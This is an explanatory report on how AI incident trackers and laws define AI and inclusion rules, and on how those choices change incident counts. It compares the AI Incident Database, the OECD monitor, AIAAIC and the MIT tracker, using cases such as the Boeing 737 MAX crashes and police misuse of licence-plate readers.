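# How definitions of AI decide which incidents are counted as AI failures

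## What has to be true before an event is counted as an AI failure

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused or helped to cause harm, or in which someone alleges that it did. Researchers, international organisations and regulators collect such events, partly to prevent them from recurring and partly to hold someone to account. Each tracker (a public database that collects and counts AI incidents), law and reporting form has its own definition of an AI system and its own inclusion rule, which is the written test for whether an event counts.

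Some of Uber's self-driving cars drove through red lights, and only circumstances on the road prevented harm. The AI Incident Database, a tracker built mostly on news reports, lists this as Incident 8 because its editors accept "near harm" (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, would not count it as an AI incident because its definitions classify near misses separately, as "hazards" (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*).

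Neither body has made a mistake. They draw a line in different places, and there are at least five places to draw one. Most inclusion rules contain some version of these tests, though few set them out in a row:

1. The technology is AI.
2. It belongs to the class of AI that the rule covers.
3. It helped to cause the event.
4. The harm is of a listed kind, and bad enough.
5. The event is separate from those already on record.

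### The five tests at work

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS took bad data from a sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Whether these were AI failures depends on whether MCAS was an AI system. The AI Incident Database lists the first crash as *Incident 3*, but according to a note on the same page, MCAS may have run on "sophisticated rules" and no machine learning. The OECD's tracker, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, counts MCAS as AI without that caveat. According to the machine-written explanation in the OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020), MCAS qualifies because it "makes automated decisions based on sensor data", a criterion that a thermostat would also meet.

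Public trackers mostly don't limit themselves to one class of AI, but laws do. The EU's AI Act attaches its reporting duties to "high-risk" systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 applies only to frontier models, those trained with more than a set amount of computation. Researchers also impose such limits, often for convenience. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose to investors, but covers only firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That excludes OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

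Causation is harder to check. The OECD's wording covers an AI system that led to harm "directly or indirectly". Editors at the AI Incident Database use a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). MCAS easily qualifies. But the sensor that gave it false data had already failed on the plane's previous flight, so a rule that counted only sole causes would probably exclude the crash. The but-for question is also about a world nobody can observe, and Paeth and colleagues accept that in some cases it cannot be answered, whatever the reporting rules.

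The two crashes also show that the number of incidents depends on what counts as a separate event. The AI Incident Database has one numbered incident, for the first crash, and files the second under it as a "variant", its term for a new event with the same system, causes and harms. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries, one based on news about planned tests of the redesigned aircraft and the other, *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020), on news about a criminal investigation. Each entry covers both crashes, so any match between the number of entries and the number of crashes is a coincidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether a recurring failure, or one model harming many people a little, is one incident or many. The question is pressing for chatbots because a single kind of error can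 reach thousands of users in a day.

### Incident and hazard

The harm test distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that might happen. The OECD's definitions are a natural starting point because its own monitor uses them, and the OECD intends its later reporting framework, which repeats them, to serve as a global benchmark.

An AI incident, in the wording of Perset and Aranda, is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's "development, use or malfunction" leads to at least one of four harms:

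- injury or other damage to people's health, mental health included;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard lists the same harms as that of an AI incident, but it applies when a system "could plausibly lead to" an incident and has not done so.

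In the list of harms, financial loss and damage to a company's reputation fall under property, and hate speech and disinformation fall under rights. Deliberate misuse counts, and training a model on copyrighted work can count even before anyone has used the model. The paper also grades incidents by severity. A "serious AI incident" requires a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or something comparably grave, and an "AI disaster" is a serious incident that may overwhelm a community's own capacity to cope. The paper leaves each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious, and the EU's definition of a "serious incident" differs from California's definition of a "critical safety incident".

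Investigators can check for actual harm because there is a victim or at least a damaged object. Potential harm is a risk, which depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Perset and Aranda give the example of a chemical plant, where the same explosion is a greater risk if the plant is in a crowded district. The word "plausibly" sets no minimum likelihood. In May 2026 floodwater stranded a driverless Waymo car in the United States, with no injury or property damage, and the OECD monitor labelled the event a hazard, which seems right. In December 2026 the monitor also listed a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion of asset values, a scenario the entry describes as speculative. The AI Incident Database would exclude such a forecast by default. Each item adds one to the monitor's running total, which combines incidents and hazards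 and stood at about 19,533 in early December.

Whether an event is labelled an incident or a hazard can depend on its news coverage rather than on the event itself. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes giving each event the most common classification among its news articles. An event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards.

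Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes four levels. A hazard is a flaw in the system, a "situation" is that flaw exposed to the outside world, a near miss is an event that could have done harm, and a harm event is one that did. The paper counts both near misses and harm events as incidents, while the OECD counts only harm events. Uber's red-light cases are near misses, so they are incidents under the paper's definition but not the OECD's.

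### A hundred events under two rules

An invented example shows how this affects the total. Suppose that in one country, in one year, software played some part in exactly 100 events that harmed somebody, even if the harm was only a wasted afternoon. An editor with a broad rule and an official with a narrow one each review all 100, and both know every fact about them.

| Test | Broad rule | Left | Narrow rule | Left |
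|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | | 100 |
| Is it AI? | Any software that makes automated decisions | 80 | Only software that learned from data | 50 |
| Is it in the covered class? | No limit | 80 | Only uses on a high-risk list | 30 |
| Did it help cause the event? | It contributed in some way | 60 | The harm would not have happened without it | 20 |
| Is the harm on the list? | Any injury, financial loss or violation of rights | 54 | Death, serious injury or something as grave | 8 |
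| Is it a separate event? | One record per fault in each organisation | 48 | One record per fault | 6 |

The editor publishes 48 and the official publishes 6. That is an eightfold difference, over identical events.

The broad total is about eight times the narrow one because the differences between the two rules multiply across five tests. Starting from 100 events and multiplying by the share that passes each test, the broad rule counts 100 × 0.80 × 1.00 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.89, or 48, and the narrow rule counts 100 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.67 × 0.40 × 0.75, or 6. The widest gap is in the harm test, which 90% of events pass under the broad rule and 40% under the narrow rule, a factor of 2.25. The other four gaps are factors of between 1.1 and 1.7, small enough that two sensible drafters could differ by that much without noticing.

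If the official relaxed only the harm test, to the editor's standard, 18 events would pass it instead of 8. At the same rate of merging, the official total would rise from 6 to 13 or 14, even though nothing had got worse that year. If the country replaced the narrow rule with the broad one, the total would rise from 6 to 48.

The severity threshold removes 12 events in the narrow column, but that number depends on the order of the tests. An event that is neither AI nor serious is removed by whichever of those two tests comes first. Changing the order of the first four tests can therefore change how many events each one removes, but not how many pass all four. The hundred events include no near misses, since every one did some harm. A rule that counts near misses would add an unknown number of events, and its total could exceed 100.

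### Happened, noticed, met the definition

The editor and the official had perfect information, which no real tracker has. A published total is the number of noticed events that met the definition, though people also take it to mean the number that happened or the number that somebody noticed.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between these for one harm: conversations in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them.

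| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching records | 2 | 12 |
| OECD monitor, matching records | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The estimate in the bottom row is uncertain. It rests on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and on OpenAI's figures for how often its models respond badly. The researchers apply both to every other company's chatbot and give the result medium confidence. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, there would still be tens of thousands of conversations, compared with at most 77 records. Most of the gap arises because the estimate counts conversations, while trackers mostly record deaths, injuries and lawsuits. Journalists have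 nothing to report when a bad answer has no visible consequences.

A single record can cover harm to many people. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the 12 records from 2025 describe between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these instances come from two records that describe patterns across many users.

The AI Incident Database's raw counts are more misleading about the trend than about the level. They show a sixfold rise, while the estimated number of bad conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7. Over the same period, the number of conversations in which users raised the subject tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from roughly 60% to a third. Raw counts can't show this fall because they combine the rate of harm per use with the scale of use and people's readiness to report.

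Some events are also more likely to be noticed than others. *Whose Risks Count?* warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, and the OECD's *AI Incidents* page says that events reported in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of the whole. Other industries have a better idea of how many events they miss. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of them reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Analysts can use an estimate like that to correct a count, but nobody has one for AI as a whole.

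### Who must report, and who answers for the harm

A poor definition of AI leads a tracker's editors to publish a misleading number. In legislation, it also moves duties from one party to another. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a legal definition determines the obligations and liabilities of everyone from the maker of a model to the business that uses it.

Suppose a hospital runs a diagnostic program built on another company's general-purpose model, and the program contributes to a patient's death. If EU law treats the program as a high-risk system, both its provider and the hospital have reporting duties, according to Mengesha and colleagues. If the event falls only under the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, the model's provider must report it but the hospital need not. California's law requires only frontier developers to report. The applicable law therefore determines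 whether anyone must report the death, who must do so, and to which authority.

Whether an event counts as an AI failure depends partly on whether the definition covers use as well as malfunction. The OECD counts both, so a fraud carried out with a cloned voice is an AI incident even if the cloning software worked exactly as its makers intended. Under a rule limited to malfunctions, it would be an ordinary fraud, and no AI company would be named in the record. Being named does not mean that a company was found at fault. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors that an "implicated" system need not be solely responsible, and that its developer need not have broken any law.

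How broad a rule should be depends on its purpose. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, found that few serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for conflicting designs. Engineers trying to learn from failures also need to hear about near misses and small mishaps, which happens only if people report them freely. A company that expects to be fined for reporting has an incentive to read the definition as narrowly as it legally can. Wei and Heim suggest running a voluntary system for sharing lessons, modeled on the one in American aviation, and a separate system through which members of the public can report harms and trigger an audit.

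## The AI Incident Database and its rule for what counts as AI

A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020. The database draws on news stories, court filings, academic papers and company notices. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) explain in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* that anyone can submit one of these, and that the editors also search for cases. Hoffmann and Frase wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group that helped to draft the database's first criteria and later coded some of its records.

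### From a news report to a numbered record

A submitted document enters the database as a "report". An editor then searches the existing records for the same event. If the event already has a record, the editor adds the report to it as further evidence. If not, the editor opens a new record with its own number, called an incident ID, and writes a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. The editor also tags who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and which technology was involved. A later lawsuit, recall or apology goes under the same incident ID.

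Atherton and McGregor describe the database as a record of publicly documented allegations, which is why so many of its titles contain "reportedly". The editors don't investigate events themselves. They can include an incident based on one source if that source clearly supports the date, the system, the harm and how the harm came about.

On 19 September 2026, the highest incident number on the home page of the AI Incident Database was 1697. The database may hold fewer live records than that, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. The total was slightly over 400 in December 2022, when *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) appeared. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025.

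The database assigns incident numbers in order of entry, and its editors often add old events. The five records on the home page that September included a police officer's arrest in Kansas in 2022, police misconduct in California in 2023 and a knife attack in Zurich in 2024. The total can therefore jump because editors added more records that month, even if incidents did not become more frequent.

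### The definition and the five questions

Version 2 of Atherton and McGregor's guide, dated 1 October 2026, defines artificial intelligence by what a machine does. The term covers capabilities "commonly associated with human intelligence", such as prediction, classification, perception, reasoning and the use of ordinary language. An AI system is the whole "technical or sociotechnical arrangement" in which such a capability plays a meaningful role. It can include sensors, databases, written rules, machinery, human operators and an organisation's workflows.

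This definition doesn't require machine learning. It also counts people as part of the AI system, which makes it very broad. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. The staff were part of the system that ran the train, so the definition, read literally, counts the crash as an AI system failure. Atherton and McGregor rule out such cases by adding that the AI component itself must help to cause the harm. Hoffmann and Frase use the Delhi crash as an example and also exclude it. They contrast it with the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, where the car's model was poor at recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians.

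An editor who has a candidate event works through five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Is an AI system identifiable, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the AI help to produce the harm?
4. Is there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

The severity threshold is low. A court filing that somebody had to correct can qualify, and so can a wrongly suspended account.

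The editors answer the third question with the but-for test. An event fails if the harm would probably have happened without the AI system. The system can contribute by action or omission, and deliberate misuse counts as well as malfunction. In practice, the editors apply the test generously. The Zurich knife attack, which seriously injured three five-year-old boys, is Incident 1691 because the attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan it. People planned knife attacks long before chatbots existed, and it is hard to know whether this one would have gone differently without ChatGPT, but the editors included it anyway.

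Under the guide, whether an event is a near harm depends on what stopped the accident. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the event is a near harm and counts as an incident. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually isn't a near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

Atherton and McGregor also list material that editors should presume to be outside the incident collection:

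- forecasts, thought experiments and speculative scenarios;
- general criticism of a product or technology;
- model errors that stay inside testing or private drafts;
- demonstrations of a security weakness that has caused no harm or near harm;
- routine downtime;
- stories in which AI is only a label, a funding goal or a corporate connection;
- aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events.

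A concrete harmful event can overturn any of these presumptions. Some excluded reports go into a separate list of "issues", which McGregor and colleagues introduced in 2022 after a backlog of such reports built up. One of their examples was research on altered street signs that fool image-recognition software, a weakness nobody had yet exploited.

Excluding aggregate claims from the database's incidents leaves out evidence of how often a system goes wrong, which a collection of single cases can't provide. For example, a study showing that a hiring tool rejected women at twice the rate of men would normally be classed as an issue rather than an incident until someone could identify the decisions involved.

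### The rule applied to easy cases

Most of the guide's own examples come in contrasting pairs or near-pairs, and they show which question does the work.

| Event | Classification | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| An automated car is in a collision | Incident | A specific event, a known system and physical harm |
| A company's AI programme exposes employee data through ordinary access controls | Out of scope | AI was the programme's purpose, and no AI component caused the leak |
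| Thousands of people temporarily lose access to a chatbot | Out of scope, unless serious harm followed | Inconvenience is not harm, however many people it affects |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer and nobody relies on it | Usually an issue or a product error | No consequence |
| A lawyer files a document containing invented citations | Incident | The error entered a court's work |
| A colleague catches the same citations in a private draft | Usually an issue or a product error | No consequence |

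The leak of employee data was caused by a badly set permission, so it does not count as an incident. It would have counted if a chatbot had disclosed the same files, even though the harm to the employees would have been the same. That seems right for a database about AI, but it means that harm alone never determines whether an event is counted.

In the last two rows the model makes the same mistake, but somebody checked its work in only one of them. The database therefore records errors that nobody caught, so a law firm with careful reviewers will generate fewer incidents than a careless one using the same software. Similarly, under the outage rule, a chatbot outage counts as an incident if it interrupts emergency care, though an outage that doesn't may have the same cause.

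### The Boeing 737 MAX

The AI Incident Database's entry for the first 737 MAX crash, *Crashes with Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS)*, lists Boeing as the alleged developer and deployer of "an AI system". Of the 19 reports editors have attached to it, only one, an essay on the blogging site Medium, mentions AI in its headline. The other headlines are about a faulty sensor, the pilots, Boeing's bulletins and the accident investigation.

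Harm and causation are not in doubt, so the listing depends on the second question. Boeing describes MCAS as a "flight control law" designed to activate in manual flight, with the flaps up, at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). A generous editor could argue that MCAS counts as AI because it detected a dangerous state and acted in the pilot's place, and the guide allows an AI system to include sensors, rules and mechanical parts.

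On a stricter interpretation of the guide, MCAS was not AI, because it compared a number with a limit. Rules can form part of an AI system under the guide, but some capability associated with human intelligence must still play a meaningful role, and it is hard to find one here. According to the official accident report, quoted in the same database entry, the left sensor on the Ethiopian Airlines flight showed an angle about 59 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down anyway. Software with any capacity to assess its surroundings would have had grounds to question the left sensor's value. The stricter interpretation is the stronger one, although CSET's annotators left the point open. Hoffmann and Frase are also cautious, calling the technology behind the crashes an "algorithmic system".

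Removing the entry would lower the database's total by one, but it would have a much larger effect on any tally of deaths. A tally based on incident descriptions already misses many deaths. The description of Incident 3 includes the 189 people killed in the first crash, but the 157 killed in the second appear further down the page, in a variant still marked "unreviewed".

### A police officer and a licence-plate reader

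Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California. He pleaded guilty to contacting a woman thousands of times over nine months and to using confidential police databases to track her, her romantic partners and his wife. Some of the tracking relied on the city's licence-plate readers. Voice of OC's *Will Costa Mesa Ditch License Plate Surveillance Cameras After Cop Stalking Scandal* (2026) reports that the 46 cameras, supplied by Flock, photograph passing vehicles, read the plates and compare them with law enforcement databases.

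Under the guide, a license plate reader is an AI system because reading a plate from a photograph is a form of perception. The officer counts as one of its operators, and Atherton and McGregor list surveillance among the malicious uses that qualify. The officer pleaded guilty, which is stronger evidence than most records have.

The but-for test is less straightforward because the answer depends on how an editor describes the harm. The officer needed only a phone to send the messages. Hoodline (2026) reports that he also ran unauthorised searches on the California Law Enforcement Telecommunications System, an ordinary police records network. Without the cameras, he would probably still have abused police databases to harass a woman, but he could not have seen where particular cars had been. The editors' title describes the second of these harms, while the prosecutors' headline is closer to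 the first and mentions neither cameras nor AI.

Hoffmann and Frase set a stricter test, under which the harm must be linked to "the AI functionality itself" and not just to a system that includes AI. In Costa Mesa, automatic plate reading created the log of car movements that an officer searched, so the listing is defensible as a case of AI-enabled surveillance, though not as a case of AI getting something wrong. A strict reader could say that the software read the plates correctly and that the fault lay in the officer's access to the database, which would make the case resemble the employee data leak that the guide excludes. The two cases still differ, because AI produced the log in Costa Mesa but not the leaked employee data.

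A case in Denver fits a strict test better, because police based a false accusation partly on the system's output. According to the OECD's *Denver Woman Wrongly Accused of Theft Due to AI-Driven Flock Camera Error* (2025), police relied on Flock's data when they accused a woman of stealing a package, and she received a court summons that was later voided.

The AI Incident Database has other records like the Costa Mesa one. Incident 1690, the Kansas arrest, also involved an officer who used Flock's system to follow his estranged wife, and Incident 1595 is *Deputies in Cherokee County, Georgia, Allegedly Misused Automated License Plate Reader Data*. Other organisations group such events differently. The OECD's *Police Misuse of Flock AI License Plate Cameras* (2026) covers officers in Georgia and California in a single entry. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License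 Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reports dozens of stalking cases and treats them as abuse of plate readers, so it does not need to decide whether the readers are AI. If the editors of the AI Incident Database added each of those cases, their total would rise by dozens even though no AI system had become less reliable.

The Kansas and California stalking cases are also similar enough to be variants of one incident, but each has its own number. The guide allows this when merging cases would hide distinct actors, places or institutional responses. That exception would apply equally well to the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved different airlines and countries but are counted as one incident.

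### From adaptive criteria to written defaults

The editors used to be more reluctant to fix what counts as AI. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* contrasts AI with aviation, where an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. Computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on what artificial intelligence is, so the editors adopted "adaptive criteria", a set of rules for accepting or rejecting reports, which they expanded as new cases came in.

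McGregor and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most decisions depended on whether someone was alleging that the event met the criteria. This usually spared editors from having to rule on whether a piece of software was really AI, but it also meant that a journalist's choice of words could bring an event into the database.

Version 2 gives more of that judgement to the editors. It includes a definition of AI, a fixed set of questions and a list of presumptions. Editors should ignore labels such as "AI" or "agentic" unless evidence supports them. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they can reclassify or remove the record. Some of the old flexibility remains, because the rules are defaults and editors may depart from them. They should leave a short note for important departures, such as an unusual choice about where one event ends and another begins.

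The new rules apply to new records and those under active revision. Broad changes to older records are supposed to wait for a planned audit, so a listing as old as Incident 3 can remain even if no one has checked it against the current definition. A chart of the database's growth since 2020 therefore combines entries that editors admitted under different rules.

### What the Georgetown annotators found

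CSET's researchers made the most direct attempt to find out how many of the database's incidents involve AI. Their first round of annotation covered about 100 incidents and had no question about whether AI was involved. Annotators could add free-form tags for the technology, and according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, they tagged 19 incidents with "machine learning". The tag was optional, so some of the other 80 or so incidents may also have involved machine learning.

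In the second round, annotators answered a direct question: "Does the incident involve an AI system?" The instructions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* told them to answer "maybe" when they could not easily tell AI from an automated system or a set of expert rules. They also answered a separate question about whether the technology's behaviour could be directly linked to the harm. Two people coded each incident independently, colleagues reviewed their answers, and CSET checked a random selection before publication.

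CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since stopped, according to its project page (CSET 2023, since updated). Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with these classifications in 2024. The coded incidents were not a random sample, so the results don't describe the whole database.

CSET published the split between yes, maybe and no as a chart without a table of counts. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* does show how many incidents in each sector meet CSET's full definition of AI harm. That definition requires an identifiable victim, a harm or risk of harm, a direct link to the technology's behaviour, and an AI system.

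| Sector | All coded incidents | Meeting CSET's definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| All sectors, including those not shown | 268 | 174 | 65% |

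The bottom row adds up sector labels, so it counts an incident more than once if it has several labels. Even so, about a third of the entries drop out under the narrower definition. That is a rough upper limit on the share that involved no AI, because incidents also dropped out if they lacked a harm or a causal link. The definition has a clearer effect on comparisons between sectors. Education and law enforcement have almost the same number of coded incidents, but under CSET's definition law enforcement has more than twice as many as education.

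Hoffmann later drew a random sample of 200 incidents from the database and sorted them by how the harm came about. AI failures in the ordinary sense, meaning errors, malfunctions or bias, played a part in 89 of them, fewer than half. In the others, the causes included deliberate misuse, systems built to do harm, poor human oversight, and software that worked as intended in a setting where it hurt people.

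### Is the broad rule a good one?

The practical argument for a broad definition is that editors often can't apply a narrower one. Public sources rarely explain how a system works, and companies seldom disclose it. For 48 incidents in her sample, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an existing model or built one for a harmful purpose. An editor who accepted only incidents involving machine learning would often have to guess, and would probably be more likely to include products whose makers advertise them as AI.

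Simple software can also do serious harm. Hoffmann argues that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities. One of her examples is Starbucks's scheduling software, which left staff with unpredictable hours and pay by matching shifts to predicted customer numbers. Doing that didn't require sophisticated software. A similar argument applies to the benefits systems discussed in later sections.

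The best argument for the broad rule is that researchers with a narrower definition can discard records they don't want, but can't recover events that the editors rejected. This assumes that the records contain enough information to filter by. CSET's coding would have supplied some of that information, but CSET stopped coding in 2024, and the database has roughly doubled in size since then.

The objection to the rule is that it groups together events with very different causes. Paeth and colleagues describe the difficulty this creates for the database's editors. A second coding scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, is meant to identify the technical cause of each incident, but there is no technical failure to identify when a deepfake tool does exactly what its user wanted. They also regard harms to society as perhaps the hardest incidents to compare with others. For example, YouTube allegedly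 recommended more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election result. The database counts this as one incident, as it would a car crash, although it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed.

Better definitions only partly help. Paeth and colleagues found that repeated work on CSET's instructions reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people's different cultural and personal experiences affect what they count as harm. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the play. Some annotators might consider this only an annoyance, while others might count distress to the fans or the referee as harm.

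Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of how much people use each system. A company's count may be high because it sells many products or because editors once applied a tag too freely. The count can also change when an editor merges two versions of the company's name.

The broad rule is a small problem for someone looking for past cases to learn from, since an irrelevant record takes a minute to dismiss. It is a much bigger problem for someone counting AI failures. The database could serve both by keeping its rule and adding CSET's yes, maybe or no to every record, but someone would have to make that judgment for about 1,400 incidents that CSET never coded.

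## Why incident trackers report different totals

In the spring of 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 14,530 entries. Mengesha and colleagues, who compared them, think the two trackers' sources probably overlap a great deal. Hazards made up 5,312 of the monitor's entries, and excluding them reduces the ratio from about ten to one to about six to one. The rest of the gap depends on who or what searches the news, which events they accept, and how they separate one event from the next.

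### Four trackers compared

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a broader scope than either of these. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. Its public submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, invites anything "driven by or relating to AI, algorithms or automation". Under that wording, the flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX qualifies as automation, whether or not it was AI.

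AIAAIC's definition of an incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers a sudden event that "becomes public" and "causes or potentially causes harm". An event can therefore count without causing actual harm, but a failure that a company keeps secret doesn't count until someone reveals it. Other trackers also miss secret failures, but only AIAAIC's definition excludes them.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its records from the AI Incident Database and uses a language-model pipeline built by the company Arcola AI to sort them by risk, cause and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of records at 1,600. Because the two trackers share a source, they are not independent evidence of the same trend.

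The MIT AI Risk Initiative's pipeline rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. According to the initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, an incident can fall into several categories, so the category counts add up to more than the number of incidents. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. On the same page, the team says the pipeline agrees with expert consensus about as much as two experts agree with each other, but on the tracker's main page it says a systematic validation study is still incomplete.

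The last column of the table shows how many entries *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) took from each of the three trackers that collect their own events.

| Tracker | What qualifies | Who or what decides | Does potential harm count? | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Human editors, working from submissions | Near harm does; other hazards go on a separate list of issues | 1,200 |
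| OECD monitor | An AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to a listed harm, or plausibly could | Language models, working from news | Yes, under the label "hazard" | 7,027 |
| AIAAIC | A sudden, public event that causes or could cause harm and relates to AI, algorithms or automation | Reviewers, working from submissions | Yes, under the same definition | 1,478 |
| MIT tracker | Whatever the AI Incident Database has accepted | The database's editors; a language model then sorts the records | As in the AI Incident Database | None of its own |

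Those figures are cumulative. For 2025 alone, the AI Incident Database has 362 incidents, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index report, as cited by the security company RockCyber. The MIT tracker's 2025 figure comes from the same records.

The OECD's methodology page for the monitor gives two daily rates, around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another. That would be 3,650 or nearly 11,000 a year, which is 10 or 30 times the AI Incident Database's figure. The monitor's total rose by about 5,000 between the spring and early December of 2026, or 20 to 30 a day, though some of those entries may describe older events.

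### How the OECD monitor turns news into incidents

People choose what enters the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit a case when they happen to read about one, though some also use keyword alerts or search with language models.

The OECD monitor works automatically, in six steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event".
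2. The monitor retrieves the events that carry an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". There are about 1,000 a day.
3. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, reads summaries of the rest and labels each an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
4. The same models label the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them.
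5. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three of the articles and fills in details such as the type of harm and its severity.
6. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini judges whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The language models that classify events can apply that definition only to events that already have an AI tag. If reporters describe a faulty program as a computer error, the event may never reach the models, even if the program fits the definition. A simpler program that the press calls AI has a better chance of being counted.

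The software can split one event into several entries because it collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to appear as a separate event. Lawsuits, official findings and anniversary features nearly always come after those four days. The sixth step should catch some of them, but it compares summaries, and the summary of a court settlement may not look much like the summary of the death that led to it.

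Grouping by similarity can also merge unrelated events. If two officers in different states misuse the same brand of licence-plate reader, the summaries of their cases will be very similar, and the monitor does have a single entry covering police stalking in both Georgia and California.

Some entries describe no particular event. Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitor's filters also let in stories about a pattern, articles that combine many cases, and accounts of potential vulnerabilities. Removing these stories and duplicates reduced the monitor's 77 matching entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 to three cases.

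Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a tracker that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. That argument is convincing for bad advice in private conversations, but less so for a fatal driverless taxi crash, which reporters are unlikely to miss and may write about for months.

### What happens when researchers pool the trackers

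When researchers combine the trackers to get a fuller count, the total depends on how they handle overlaps. Popchanovska and colleagues left the overlaps in, so an event recorded by all three trackers could appear three times. A single tracker could also list an event twice. To study how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents, they took one article for each of 9,705 entries and had a language model list the responses each article described. The model found at least one response in 6,902 articles.

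The duplicates probably mattered little for the study's question. The study added nine subcategories, including court action and denial, to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks, and reported the results separately for each tracker. The new subcategories accounted for 37% of the labels in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and 42% in the OECD monitor. But the total of 9,705 counts entries, not distinct incidents. The OECD monitor also supplied 72% of the entries, so an average over all of them would mostly describe that tracker.

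*Whose Risks Count?*, the November 2026 study of AI incidents and companies' disclosures to investors, draws on the same three trackers. Its data come from early September 2026, by which time the trackers had grown, but it counts fewer incidents, 9,001 since the start of 2016, because the researchers screened and merged entries.

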